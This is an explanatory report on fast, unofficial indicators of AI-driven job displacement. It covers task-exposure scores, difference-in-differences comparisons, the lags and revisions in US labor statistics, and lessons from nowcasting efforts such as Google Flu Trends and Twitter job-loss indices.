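# Fast, Unofficial Indicators of AI-Driven Economic Disruption

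## What would an early sign of AI-driven disruption look like?

AI-driven displacement is the loss of jobs, hours, contracts or openings because artificial intelligence (AI) does work people used to be paid for. Governments track employment mainly through surveys and employers' reports, which come out weeks or months after the events they describe and rarely give a usable figure for a single occupation. Private firms have faster records. A freelance marketplace logs a contract the day a client posts it, and a bank can see a missing pay deposit within days. Economists call such records alternative data when they reuse them to measure the economy, and they call a series that updates daily, weekly or monthly a high-frequency indicator. Nobody yet knows how much earlier these records could reveal displacement. Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in *Anthropic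 launches AI job destruction detector* that major disruptions can take years to appear clearly in the data, citing the "China shock" of the early 2000s, when Chinese imports hit American employers. Economists still argue about that shock's effect on jobs.

### The path from AI use to official statistics

Suppose an insurer starts drafting its routine letters with AI. Freelancers would probably feel the change first, because ending an arrangement with an outside writer takes one email. Next, the insurer stops advertising for junior correspondence staff, or advertises instead for someone who can check AI drafts. Hiring then falls. Layoffs come later because they involve severance pay, legal risk and bad feeling. After that, households lose income, spend less, and rely on credit cards or small-dollar loans (short-term loans of a few hundred dollars, such as payday loans or wage advances from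 an app).

| Step | Where it might show |
|---|---|
| Firms use AI at work | AI companies' usage logs, business surveys |
| They cut outside contracts | Freelance platforms |
| They post fewer or different jobs | Job boards, including the wording of adverts |
| They hire fewer people | Payroll processors' records |
| They lay people off | Payroll records, unemployment claims, web searches, social posts |
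| Household income falls | Pay deposits in bank accounts |
| Spending and borrowing change | Card debt, small-dollar loans, late payments |
| Official statistics record it | Monthly and quarterly government releases |

Some sources fit their row badly. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cautions that job postings capture the demand employers state when they recruit, which can differ from the work done inside the firm. Searches are worse, since a worker may look up unemployment benefits the morning after a layoff or, out of worry, months before one. Analysts already follow several of these series for the economy as a whole, but the totals don't isolate the effect of AI. Berger's weekly roundup, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026), covers unemployment claims, postings on the job site Indeed, weekly employment growth from the payroll processor ADP,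 and firms' headcount plans.

The order in the table is a hypothesis, and parts of it are open to doubt. In a simulated labor market, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) found that when demand for firms' output responded weakly to price, slower hiring eliminated 13.0 human jobs and layoffs eliminated 8.6. When demand responded somewhat more strongly, layoffs eliminated more jobs than slower hiring did. So the familiar claim that hiring falls before headcount may not hold in every industry. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even while the technology improves smoothly. If that is right, some occupations would skip the quiet early steps and go from apparently fine to mass layoffs. A firm might also cut staff because it expects AI to work, before anyone there uses it much. And a freelancer who loses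 clients may borrow long before any payroll record changes.

The most direct evidence from inside a heavy user of AI fits the first half of the path. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) worked six times as many hours as employees, and that junior roles made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. The paper suggests that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That may be so, but Anthropic builds the technology, and the number of junior hires could have risen even as their share fell.

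### Four tests for a fast signal

A signal's lead time is how much earlier than the official figure it lets analysts distinguish a trend from noise. A daily series that needs four months of data to do this has no lead over a monthly survey that needs three.

Noise is movement in an indicator caused by something other than what it is meant to track, such as holidays, a large client leaving a platform, or a small sample. The noisier the indicator, the larger a change must be before anyone can detect it. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compares more and less exposed workers in a US household survey, and estimates that this comparison could detect an extra rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. A smaller effect could be real and go undetected.

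A reliable series keeps measuring the same thing, has small revisions (later corrections to published figures), and rarely gives false alarms. A common problem is the composition effect, in which an average changes because the people or things in the data change, even though no individual member does. For example, a firm with ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000 pays $75,000 on average. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises 11%, to about $83,300, though nobody got a raise.

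Attribution is the ability to distinguish the effects of AI from those of a confounder, which is another cause, such as interest rates, that moves the same data at the same time. The tests conflict along the path from AI use to financial hardship. AI usage logs come early and directly concern AI, but they contain no evidence of economic loss. A missed card payment is good evidence of hardship but almost no evidence of its cause.

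### How researchers score a job's exposure

Attempts at attribution usually start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. The raw material is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that splits occupations into tasks. Its current version holds 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

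The standard exposure rating comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters judged whether access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators and GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and they chose the same label about 66% of the time. On these scores, around 19% of US workers are in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. The paper states that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

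That rating measures what AI could do. Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" also accounts for what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using traffic from August and November 2025. A task counts only if its 2023 rating was at least 0.5 and the logs contain at least 100 work-related observations of it. Fully automated use gets a weight of 1, and use that assists a person gets 0.5. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the formula as 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share. A job's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

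An invented claims clerk with three tasks shows how the two scores come apart.

| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | Use of Claude | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters | 50% | 1 | Heavy, 60% of it automated | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Match claims to company records | 30% | 0.5 | 99 observations, all assisted | 0 |
| Meet claimants at the counter | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

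Weighted by time, the 2023 rating gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. (Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks double instead of weighting by time.) Observed exposure gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. One more logged conversation about matching claims would raise that task's score from 0 to 0.5 and the whole job's from 0.40 to 0.55. Such jumps are smaller in real occupations, which have more tasks, but the formula still produces them.

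Computer programmers have the highest published score, at 75% coverage, and 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage. In the 2023 rating, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are within reach of AI, while Claude covers 33%.

The exposure scores rank occupations fairly robustly, but their levels are not robust. Mouchel and colleagues counted 5.5 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings if tasks that need extra software count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count half, and 74.1 million if they count in full. No data can settle which weight is right. The levels also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6. Outside the United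 States, more information is lost because researchers in Denmark and Britain have had to translate American occupation codes into their own, and the Danish team could keep only the occupations that matched cleanly.

Exposure scores drawn from usage logs partly reflect who uses the platform. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but make up 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation workers produce 0.7% of conversations and make up 8.8% of employment. The mix also shifts as products launch and prices change. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's usage data, fourteen months apart, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut correct for the user mix by dividing each score by the occupation's over-representation on the platform, after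 which customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top. This probably overcorrects, because if the score is simply an occupation's share of conversations, the division leaves only the occupation's size, so large occupations rise almost automatically.

### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

Exposure scores are useful in difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group likely to feel an effect with the change in a group less likely to. Suppose employment falls from 100 to 97 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 103 in less exposed jobs. The gap between the two changes is 6 points. If both groups had fallen to 97, the gap would be zero, and a recession or high interest rates would be the first explanations to consider.

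Researchers usually run this as a regression. Without the extra controls, it is

$$y_{o,t} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(E_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{o,t}$$

where $y$ is the outcome for occupation $o$ in year $t$, $\alpha_o$ absorbs fixed differences between occupations, $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever hits everyone in a given year, $E_o$ is exposure, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after AI arrives and 0 before. With $E_o$ set to 1 for exposed jobs and 0 for the others, the example gives $\beta = -6$.

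Attributing the 6 points to AI assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together, but they differ in other ways. Massenkoff and McCrory found that just before ChatGPT came out, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than workers with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree. A slump in technology or finance would therefore hit the exposed group harder even without any effect from AI.

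The method can also miss a rise in unemployment, or show a gap when there has been no net loss of jobs. If AI raised unemployment by the same amount everywhere, the gap would stay at zero. In the example, total employment is 200 both before and after, so the 6-point gap may only reflect three people moving from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, each counted once as a loss and once as a gain.

Estimates of AI's effect on employment depend on which exposure score is used. Yin and Ogut ran the same regression on American census data ten times, changing only the platform data behind the score, and the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. When they compared Anthropic's consumer and business channels, the consumer data implied that exposure lowered employment, while the business data gave an estimate of the opposite sign that was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory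 found no clear rise in exposed workers' unemployment by March 2026, and an update reported by Fortune (2026) in July found no relative worsening either, but both results rely on a single company's traffic.

### Why exposed jobs need not disappear

Even a perfect exposure score would not forecast job losses, partly because they also depend on demand for the product. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the aleximas newsletter, gives the example of a firm where ten workers each make one calculator a day, until AI lets each make ten. If customers still want ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price raises demand to 200 a day, the firm needs twenty workers.

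The textbook threshold for demand growth to offset job losses is an elasticity of 1, where a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. *Displacement Is Endogenous* puts the threshold higher. In its simulation, unemployment still rose by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5, because AI competes for the new positions as well as the old ones, and by under 1 point at elasticities of 4 and above. This is one model, but it suggests that demand growth protects jobs less than the textbook threshold implies.

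The other reason is that automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality of each task multiplies the others, so one botched step spoils the product. Suppose a worker has three hours for three tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds one unit of quality. Output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.9, slightly worse than the worker, the worker can spend 1.5 hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2. The doubling depends on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to hours, but the direction holds for any job where the parts depend on each other. Gans and Goldfarb argue that averaging exposure over tasks overstates displacement in such jobs.

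Wages can rise in an occupation that is losing jobs, so wage data alone can miss disruption. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the work of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, on research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, reports that employment in these jobs fell by a third while real hourly pay rose by nearly 40%. Autor and Thompson argue that computers removed the simpler tasks, leaving work that fewer people could do.

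The scores can also understate the risk to a job. A long-haul truck driver has a low exposure score because a chatbot cannot drive, but the job is mostly one task. Once a machine can do that task, the employer has little reason to keep the driver and saves the entire wage. The aleximas newsletter therefore ranks trucking and warehousing as more worrying than management consulting, which has a far higher exposure score. The comparison above puts trucking and warehousing jobs in the less exposed group, so if self-driving trucks began to put drivers out of work, the gap between the groups would narrow and AI's measured effect would shrink.

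## How late and how coarse are official statistics?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department agency that produces most American job figures, publishes national employment about three weeks after the period it covers, but it publishes a detailed count by occupation only once a year. A faster indicator could therefore provide data a few weeks earlier for total employment and many months earlier for a single occupation, such as claims clerks.

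### The release calendar

| Source | First figures | Later corrections | Finest job detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | 5 days after the week ends | One, a week later, usually small | None in the weekly release |
| Household survey | About 3 weeks after the survey week | No full count to correct the unemployment rate against | Occupations, with few respondents in each |
| Employer survey | About 3 weeks after the pay period | Two monthly, then a yearly one against tax records | Industry |
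| Job openings survey | About 5 weeks after the month ends | One the next month, then yearly | Industry |
| Quarterly employment census | About 2 quarters | One to four, depending on the quarter | Industry |
| Annual occupational survey | About 6 months | No routine revision | Single occupations |
| New York Fed household debt report | 5 to 6 weeks after the quarter ends | Rare | None |

The three-week figure comes from *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. It covers the two surveys in the monthly jobs report, a household survey that estimates the unemployment rate and an employer survey that estimates the number of jobs.

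The delay depends on when in the month a layoff happens. Suppose an insurer lays off 500 claims clerks on Monday, March 15, 2027. Clerks who file for benefits at once enter the claims total that comes out on March 25. The March jobs report, due on April 2 according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), will still show all 500 as employed, because both surveys cover the period around the 12th. They drop out of the insurance industry's total in the April report, due on May 7. The quarterly census won't cover the second quarter until around the end of the year. The yearly correction of the employer survey compares March levels, so on the present schedule the first correction to include this layoff is due in February 2029.

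The same thing happened on a much larger scale in 2020. One data user GAO interviewed said the jobs report did not fully capture that March's business closures until May.

Weekly unemployment claims are the fastest official series, but they leave out independent contractors, job-seekers without recent employment, and people who have used up their benefits, according to Beech (2026) in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. Many eligible workers don't know they qualify, and some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down. BLS estimates that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses claims records by occupation, which the weekly release does not include.

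The household survey records occupations every month, but Beech notes that it is hard to use for a job as specific as computer programmer. For that, analysts need the annual occupational survey, which goes to 1.2 million establishments and omits independent contractors. The job openings survey could help show a hiring slowdown, but it reports by industry, not occupation. The New York Fed's debt report, compiled from credit records, does not include borrowers' occupations.

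### How much the job count moves afterward

BLS revises each month's job count twice as late responses arrive from employers. Once a year, a benchmark revision also resets the series to the unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97% of employment. According to GAO, BLS first reported 187,000 new jobs for July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally, in February 2025, 148,000. Before benchmarking, the monthly change has a margin of error of about 130,000 at the 90% confidence level.

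The latest jobs report showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The expected gain is well within the margin of error around the reported loss. The same report revised September and October down by a combined 78,000 jobs, mostly by cutting September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000.

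Recent benchmark revisions have been large. The revision for March 2024 was the largest since 2009. For March 2025, a preliminary BLS estimate found that the survey had counted 911,000 jobs too many (reprinted in Calculated Risk, *Employment*, 2025). *CES Benchmark Announcement* (BLS, 2026) put the final figure at 862,000, or 0.5% of employment, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. Spread over twelve months, that is an error of about 72,000 jobs a month, which is probably larger than any plausible effect of AI on the national total so far.

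BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the monthly payroll survey overcounted total jobs in March 2026 by 79,000, or 0.1%. That small total combines larger errors in opposite directions. The survey overcounted retail jobs by about 155,000 and undercounted transportation and warehousing jobs by about 135,000. It also undercounted jobs in the information sector, which includes software publishers, by 87,000, or 3%, so anyone looking for AI job losses in that sector's monthly figures would have overstated any decline. These estimates could change before they become final in February 2027. Errors also grow with geographic detail. For September 2025, the BLS benchmark revisions for individual states averaged 0.9% and ranged from −3.7% to 1.4%.

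Benchmarking also does little to show when employment changed. Decker (2026) explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that BLS spreads the correction evenly over the preceding months. If the survey missed 100,000 layoffs that all happened in January, the correction would subtract about 8,300 jobs a month starting the previous April. The corrected total would be right, but the series would be little help in matching job losses to the release of an AI model.

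Decker, a Federal Reserve economist, still regards the survey as highly accurate by the standards of economic data. Its revisions have averaged less than half the size of those to gross domestic product. The source of the recent errors is more worrying. New and closing businesses are hard to survey, so BLS estimates their net effect with a model. The model's forecasts accounted for more than 70% of published private job gains in the year to March 2025, but Decker attributes only 14% of the 2025 benchmark revision to the model, and the rest to employers who didn't respond or whose answers disagreed with their tax records.

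### Fewer people answer

The employer survey's response rate fell from 61% in April 2015 to 42.6% in March 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*. BLS still gets answers from nearly all the employers that actively take part, but fewer agree to take part. The household survey's rate fell from 87% to 69% over roughly the same decade, and Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* reports 64% for November 2025, when a government shutdown had disrupted the survey. The job openings survey's rate fell most, from 68% in April 2014 to about 33% a decade later, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

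A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. The studies GAO reviewed found limited bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021.

The Current Population Survey, the household survey used to measure unemployment, has become less precise. Its sample is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population is 61% larger. BLS calculates in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Confirming a change of 0.18 points took one month of data twenty years ago and now takes two. In April 2025, BLS relaxed its standard, requiring the survey to be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 points instead of 0.2.

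### How big a change has to be

The national rate is the easy case. Take a group of 1,000 sampled people, 4% of whom are unemployed. If the survey were a simple random sample, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1000}} \approx 0.0062,$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. A month-to-month change involves two such errors, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.9 points. By the usual 95% convention, a change has to exceed 1.96 times that, about 1.7 points, to stand out from chance. Unemployment in the group would have to rise from 4% to more than 5.7%.

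BLS says that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, so 1,000 respondents correspond to 3.5 million workers, more than most single occupations employ. An occupation with 350,000 workers would have about 100 respondents, four of them unemployed, and the threshold would be about 5.4 points. Only about one sample in seven would include any of the insurer's 500 clerks.

The survey's design makes this worse. Interviewers visit clusters of nearby households, which tend to be alike, and statisticians then weight the answers, so 1,000 respondents provide less information than 1,000 people chosen independently. Interviewing many of the same households again the next month recovers some of the loss for estimates of change.

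An analyst watching 100 groups would also get about five false alarms in a month when nothing had changed. Comparing three-month averages would lower the threshold from 1.7 points to about 1 at best, but it would use up the lead time the analyst hoped to gain.

### The most direct official test so far

Massenkoff and McCrory compensate for the small samples by pooling many occupations and several years of the household survey. Their March 2026 paper compares the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure (the score built from Claude usage) with the 30% whose jobs have none. They chose unemployment as the main outcome because an unemployed person wants work and can't find it. A fall in job postings for one role, by contrast, may coincide with a rise in postings for a related one.

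Their finding of no clear rise in exposed workers' unemployment rests on the gap between the two groups, which has widened slightly since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, by an amount indistinguishable from zero. The test's detection limit is about 1 percentage point. The November figures of 6.9 million unemployed and a 4.0% rate imply a labor force of about 172 million, so the exposed quarter is about 43 million people. About 400,000 more exposed workers could therefore be out of a job before the test reliably detected the increase.

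In one of their scenarios, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" doubles the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, which should be detectable. In another, every worker in the most exposed tenth loses their job, raising the group's rate to 43% and the national rate from 4% to 13%, increases that would be obvious without a regression.

The result for young workers is different and much less certain. Because the survey returns to the same people, Massenkoff and McCrory could count how many 22-to-25-year-olds start a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2% in unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT, the estimated drop is 14% relative to 2022. This is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such drop. Young people who didn't enter exposed occupations may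 have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other jobs or gone back to school. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than they record whether someone has a job.

The two groups differ in more than the 47% pay gap, and shocks unrelated to AI can affect them unequally. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in the unexposed group, whose jobs more often had to be done in person. A slump in restaurants and hotels would also raise unemployment among the unexposed, and could hide a real effect of AI when the two groups are compared.

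### The people unemployment leaves out

To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job in the survey week and have looked for one in the past month. The survey classifies that person by their last occupation. This method captures the layoff of a claims clerk well but other kinds of displacement poorly.

Suppose the insurer also stops hiring its usual ten trainees a year. Of the ten who would have got those jobs, three find work in shops and count as employed, four go to graduate school and count as outside the labor force, and three look for a first job without success and count as unemployed with no previous occupation. The measured unemployment rate for claims clerks therefore does not change.

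*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses the household survey, finds that the number of young workers in more exposed occupations fell while their unemployment rate hardly moved (a change of −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.30). Fewer young people entered these occupations from unemployment or from outside the labor force, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. The number moving in from other occupations did not change.

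Official statistics cover freelancers worst, even though companies can drop them with one email. A translator who loses nine out of ten clients and does a few hours' work for the last one still counts as employed. The employer survey excludes the self-employed, and the household survey often misses informal and gig work, particularly when people do only a few hours of it a week. The tax forms that report contractors' income would show the loss, but researchers have to wait one to two years for them.

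### Reforms

Many of Washington's proposals would add questions about AI to existing surveys. The fiscal 2026 spending law encouraged BLS to evaluate AI's effect on jobs, FedScoop reported. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published on March 6, a group of senators asked for AI supplements to the household survey, among other changes. The AI DATA bill, which Senator Kelly's office (2026) summarized in June, would require quarterly AI questions in a Census Bureau business survey for ten years and an annual report on AI and the workforce. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, from Senator Hassan's office, would also change the notices that large employers must give before mass layoffs. BLS has sought clearance for questions on who uses AI and for which tasks, according to FedScoop.

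These questions would improve the data on adoption but would do less to show displacement, since workers may not know why they lost their jobs. Beech complains that existing federal surveys of AI adoption often ask only yes-or-no questions and don't connect the answers to what happened to the firm's workers. More questions of the same kind still wouldn't make that connection.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* describes the idea of adding occupations to the job openings survey. This would address the right gap, but the survey samples 21,000 establishments and only about a third, or 7,000, respond. Dividing their vacancies among hundreds of occupations would leave very few in each.

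BLS proposed better questions on freelance work for its July 2026 supplement on contingent work. Its *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* describes 24 questions on work found through digital platforms. They cover the previous four weeks and include people who were not employed when interviewed. BLS runs this supplement only occasionally, so it can provide a baseline for freelance platform data but not a monthly signal.

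The reform that would reduce noise the most is a plan by BLS and the Census Bureau to let households answer online. Because people may answer differently online than to an interviewer, the agencies would first run a parallel survey of about 45,000 households for 18 months. They would then add those households to the official sample. If that raised the number of eligible households from 60,000 to 100,000 with the same response rate, the 1.7-point threshold would fall to about 1.3 points. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year, and GAO warns that funding constraints may delay it.

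Other proposals rely on records that already exist. Some states now collect job titles and hours in the wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance, which could eventually give a near-complete count by occupation. Australia's statistics bureau, according to Decker, published weekly payroll figures from tax withholding records between 2020 and March 2025, then ended the series to build the same data into a monthly earnings indicator. In the United States, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported in August that the department would supplement its statistics with data from technology firms, and that Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh had set up a task force on new data sources. Officials at BLS and Census told GAO that they generally doubted outside data could go directly into the jobs report, partly because definitions differ and a private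 supplier could go out of business.

### What the official data do better

Payroll companies have data only on their clients' employees, while the household survey also covers people who are on no company's payroll, including those who have given up looking for work. Its published history goes back to 1948. For these reasons, Massenkoff and McCrory still needed the survey to look for job losses, even though they have access to Anthropic's own usage records.

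Official records can also follow a worker from one employer to another. The Census Bureau links quarterly wage records in its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, though the data lag by four to six months and don't include occupations. Researchers can use them to distinguish a worker who moved to a better job from one who spent six months out of work. In a payroll processor's data, both may disappear when they leave a client firm.

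Private series can be far more detailed. The payroll tracker in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers more than 730 occupations every month, but the lab acknowledges that its fixed set of 25,000 firms does not represent the whole US labor market. Analysts judge the error in such a sample by comparing it with the quarterly employment census. Decker argues that nobody outside the statistical agencies can replicate this kind of check, so anyone publishing a faster index has to wait about two quarters to find out how wrong it was.

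## What has nowcasting research learned about fast data?

A nowcast estimates an official figure for the present or recent past before the agency publishes it. Researchers have built nowcasts from web searches, social posts and payroll records since the late 2000s, and they can check nearly all of them against the official figure once it is published. Nobody has a comparable set of tests for AI-driven displacement, so the older tests are the best guide to how far to trust fast data.

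### How a nowcast works

Take weekly claims for unemployment benefits. A forecaster who knows only past claims already does fairly well, because this week usually resembles last week. A fast series, such as the share of people posting online that they have lost a job, is useful only if it improves on that. To find out, the forecaster fits a regression to past weeks:

$$\hat{y}_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \theta\, x_t$$

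Estimated claims for week $t$ equal a constant, plus a multiple of the previous week's official claims, plus a multiple of the fast series for week $t$. Real models use several past weeks of claims and several readings of the fast series. The benchmark is the same model without the fast series.

Suppose past data give $c = 20$, $\phi = 0.9$ and $\theta = 5$, with claims in thousands. Last week's claims were 220,000, and the share of job-loss posts is 4 points above its usual level. The benchmark estimate is 20 + 0.9 × 220 = 218, or 218,000 claims. The fast series adds 5 × 4 = 20, so the nowcast is 238,000. If the official figure turns out to be 235,000, the benchmark missed by 17,000 and the nowcast by 3,000.

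One good week proves little. The forecaster repeats the exercise over many weeks that played no part in fitting the model, and summarizes the misses as a root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

The gain from the fast series is the percentage by which it lowers this error relative to the benchmark. Because misses are squared, one very large miss can outweigh a hundred small ones, which matters a lot for any test that includes 2020.

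The Chicago Fed runs a more elaborate nowcast of the unemployment rate. It blends benefit claims, Google searches and other fast series to estimate the rates at which workers leave jobs and unemployed people find them. The monthly change in unemployment is then roughly $s(1-u) - fu$, where $u$ is the unemployment rate, $s$ the separation rate and $f$ the job-finding rate. If, for illustration, $u$ is 4.3%, $s$ is 1.5% and $f$ is 33%, the two terms almost cancel. If the job-finding rate drops to 30% and the separation rate stays the same, unemployment rises by about 0.15 percentage points in a month. Tracking the two rates separately therefore lets a forecaster see a hiring slowdown that happens without a rise in layoffs.

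### Why tests need the figures people had at the time

BLS first reported that employers added 22,000 jobs in August 2025. By November 20 it had revised this to a loss of 4,000, according to Calculated Risk's *September Employment Report* (2025). A later estimate put the loss at 26,000, and the annual benchmark revision raised it to 70,000, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

A fair test of a forecasting model uses each figure as it stood on the day of the forecast. A researcher testing a model for September 2025 with the latest data would enter −70,000 for the previous month, a figure nobody had before February 2026. So the test would not show how well the model could have forecast at the time.

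BLS revises its first employment figures because it has little time to produce them. Manning and Mance write in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that the agency generally has 9 to 16 days to collect data before it starts processing the first estimate. Late survey responses arrive for another six weeks, and a newly opened firm takes at least a year to enter the sample.

Tests of private series can include information from the future too. ADP adjusts its employment counts each year to the official quarterly census, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026). Today's file of ADP's history therefore contains official information that ADP didn't have when it first published each number, so a test on that file would make ADP look more accurate than it was. ADP also revises from month to month. When it reported 90,000 new private jobs for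 September 2026, it lowered August's gain to 36,000 (Kazin, 2026, *Private sector added 90,000 jobs in September, above expectations, ADP says*).

The forecaster also has to decide which release of an official figure to treat as the truth. A bond trader cares about the first release because markets react to it, but someone looking for displaced workers should care about the final revision, even though it may take more than a year to arrive.

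### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure in nowcasting was Google's attempt to track flu. In 2008 the company began using people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the same information from doctors, but its reports were typically about two weeks behind.

Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points on flu from the CDC. With that many candidates, some terms were bound to match by accident. Searches about high school basketball correlated strongly with flu because both peak in winter, and the engineers had to remove such terms by hand. The resulting model still partly tracked winter, and it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Google then rebuilt it.

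The rebuilt model then made the opposite error and overestimated flu. In early 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that the model's estimates were more than double the CDC's, as Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues recount in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Over that period, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.486 percentage points. A simple model using only earlier CDC reports and the time of year did better, with an average error of 0.311. A third model, which combined Google's estimates with the earlier CDC data and corrected for Google's recent errors, had an average error of 0.232, 25% lower than the model without search data. The searches did contain information, but Google's model had left out past CDC data, the $\phi y_{t-1}$ term.

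News coverage of the severe 2012–13 flu season probably led some healthy people to search for flu, but that can't explain errors that began in 2011. Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it started returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Google was improving its product and had no particular reason to keep its search data comparable over time. The same could happen to a displacement index built on searches for "AI layoffs" if the search box started suggesting that phrase.

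Errors in one week also predicted errors in the next, so routine recalibration would have removed much of the problem. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Counting job-loss posts on Twitter

Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied the idea to jobs in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* (2014). They counted tweets containing phrases such as "lost my job" and combined the counts into a weekly index. They tested the index against the consensus forecast of professional economists, a harder benchmark than Google had used. It accounted for 15 to 20% of the variance of that forecast's errors.

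This gain is smaller than it sounds, because removing 20% of the variance shrinks the typical error by only $1 - \sqrt{0.8}$, or about 11%, and removing 15% shrinks it by about 8%. A forecaster who usually misses by 10,000 claims would miss by roughly 9,000. Still, professional forecasters are hard to beat, and the index responded to events such as Hurricane Sandy and the 2013 government shutdown.

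The team published the index weekly at the time, but it never became a standard indicator. Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work and similar attempts in *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* and judged that none had shown enough predictive power or robustness for practical use. One weakness was the fixed list of phrases. When they rebuilt the method with 75 phrases, 93% of the tweets it flagged did disclose unemployment, but it found only 29% of all the tweets that did.

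Missing most of the relevant posts matters because they are so rare. Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter*, put them at about one post in 10,000. They trained a language model to find these posts, choosing the training examples in rounds so that annotators didn't waste time on irrelevant ones. Lee's team used the resulting classifier, which learned from 8,838 labeled tweets. At the same 93% precision, it found 76.5% of the relevant tweets, including ones that no phrase list would anticipate, such as "needa job." It identified nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as the phrases did.

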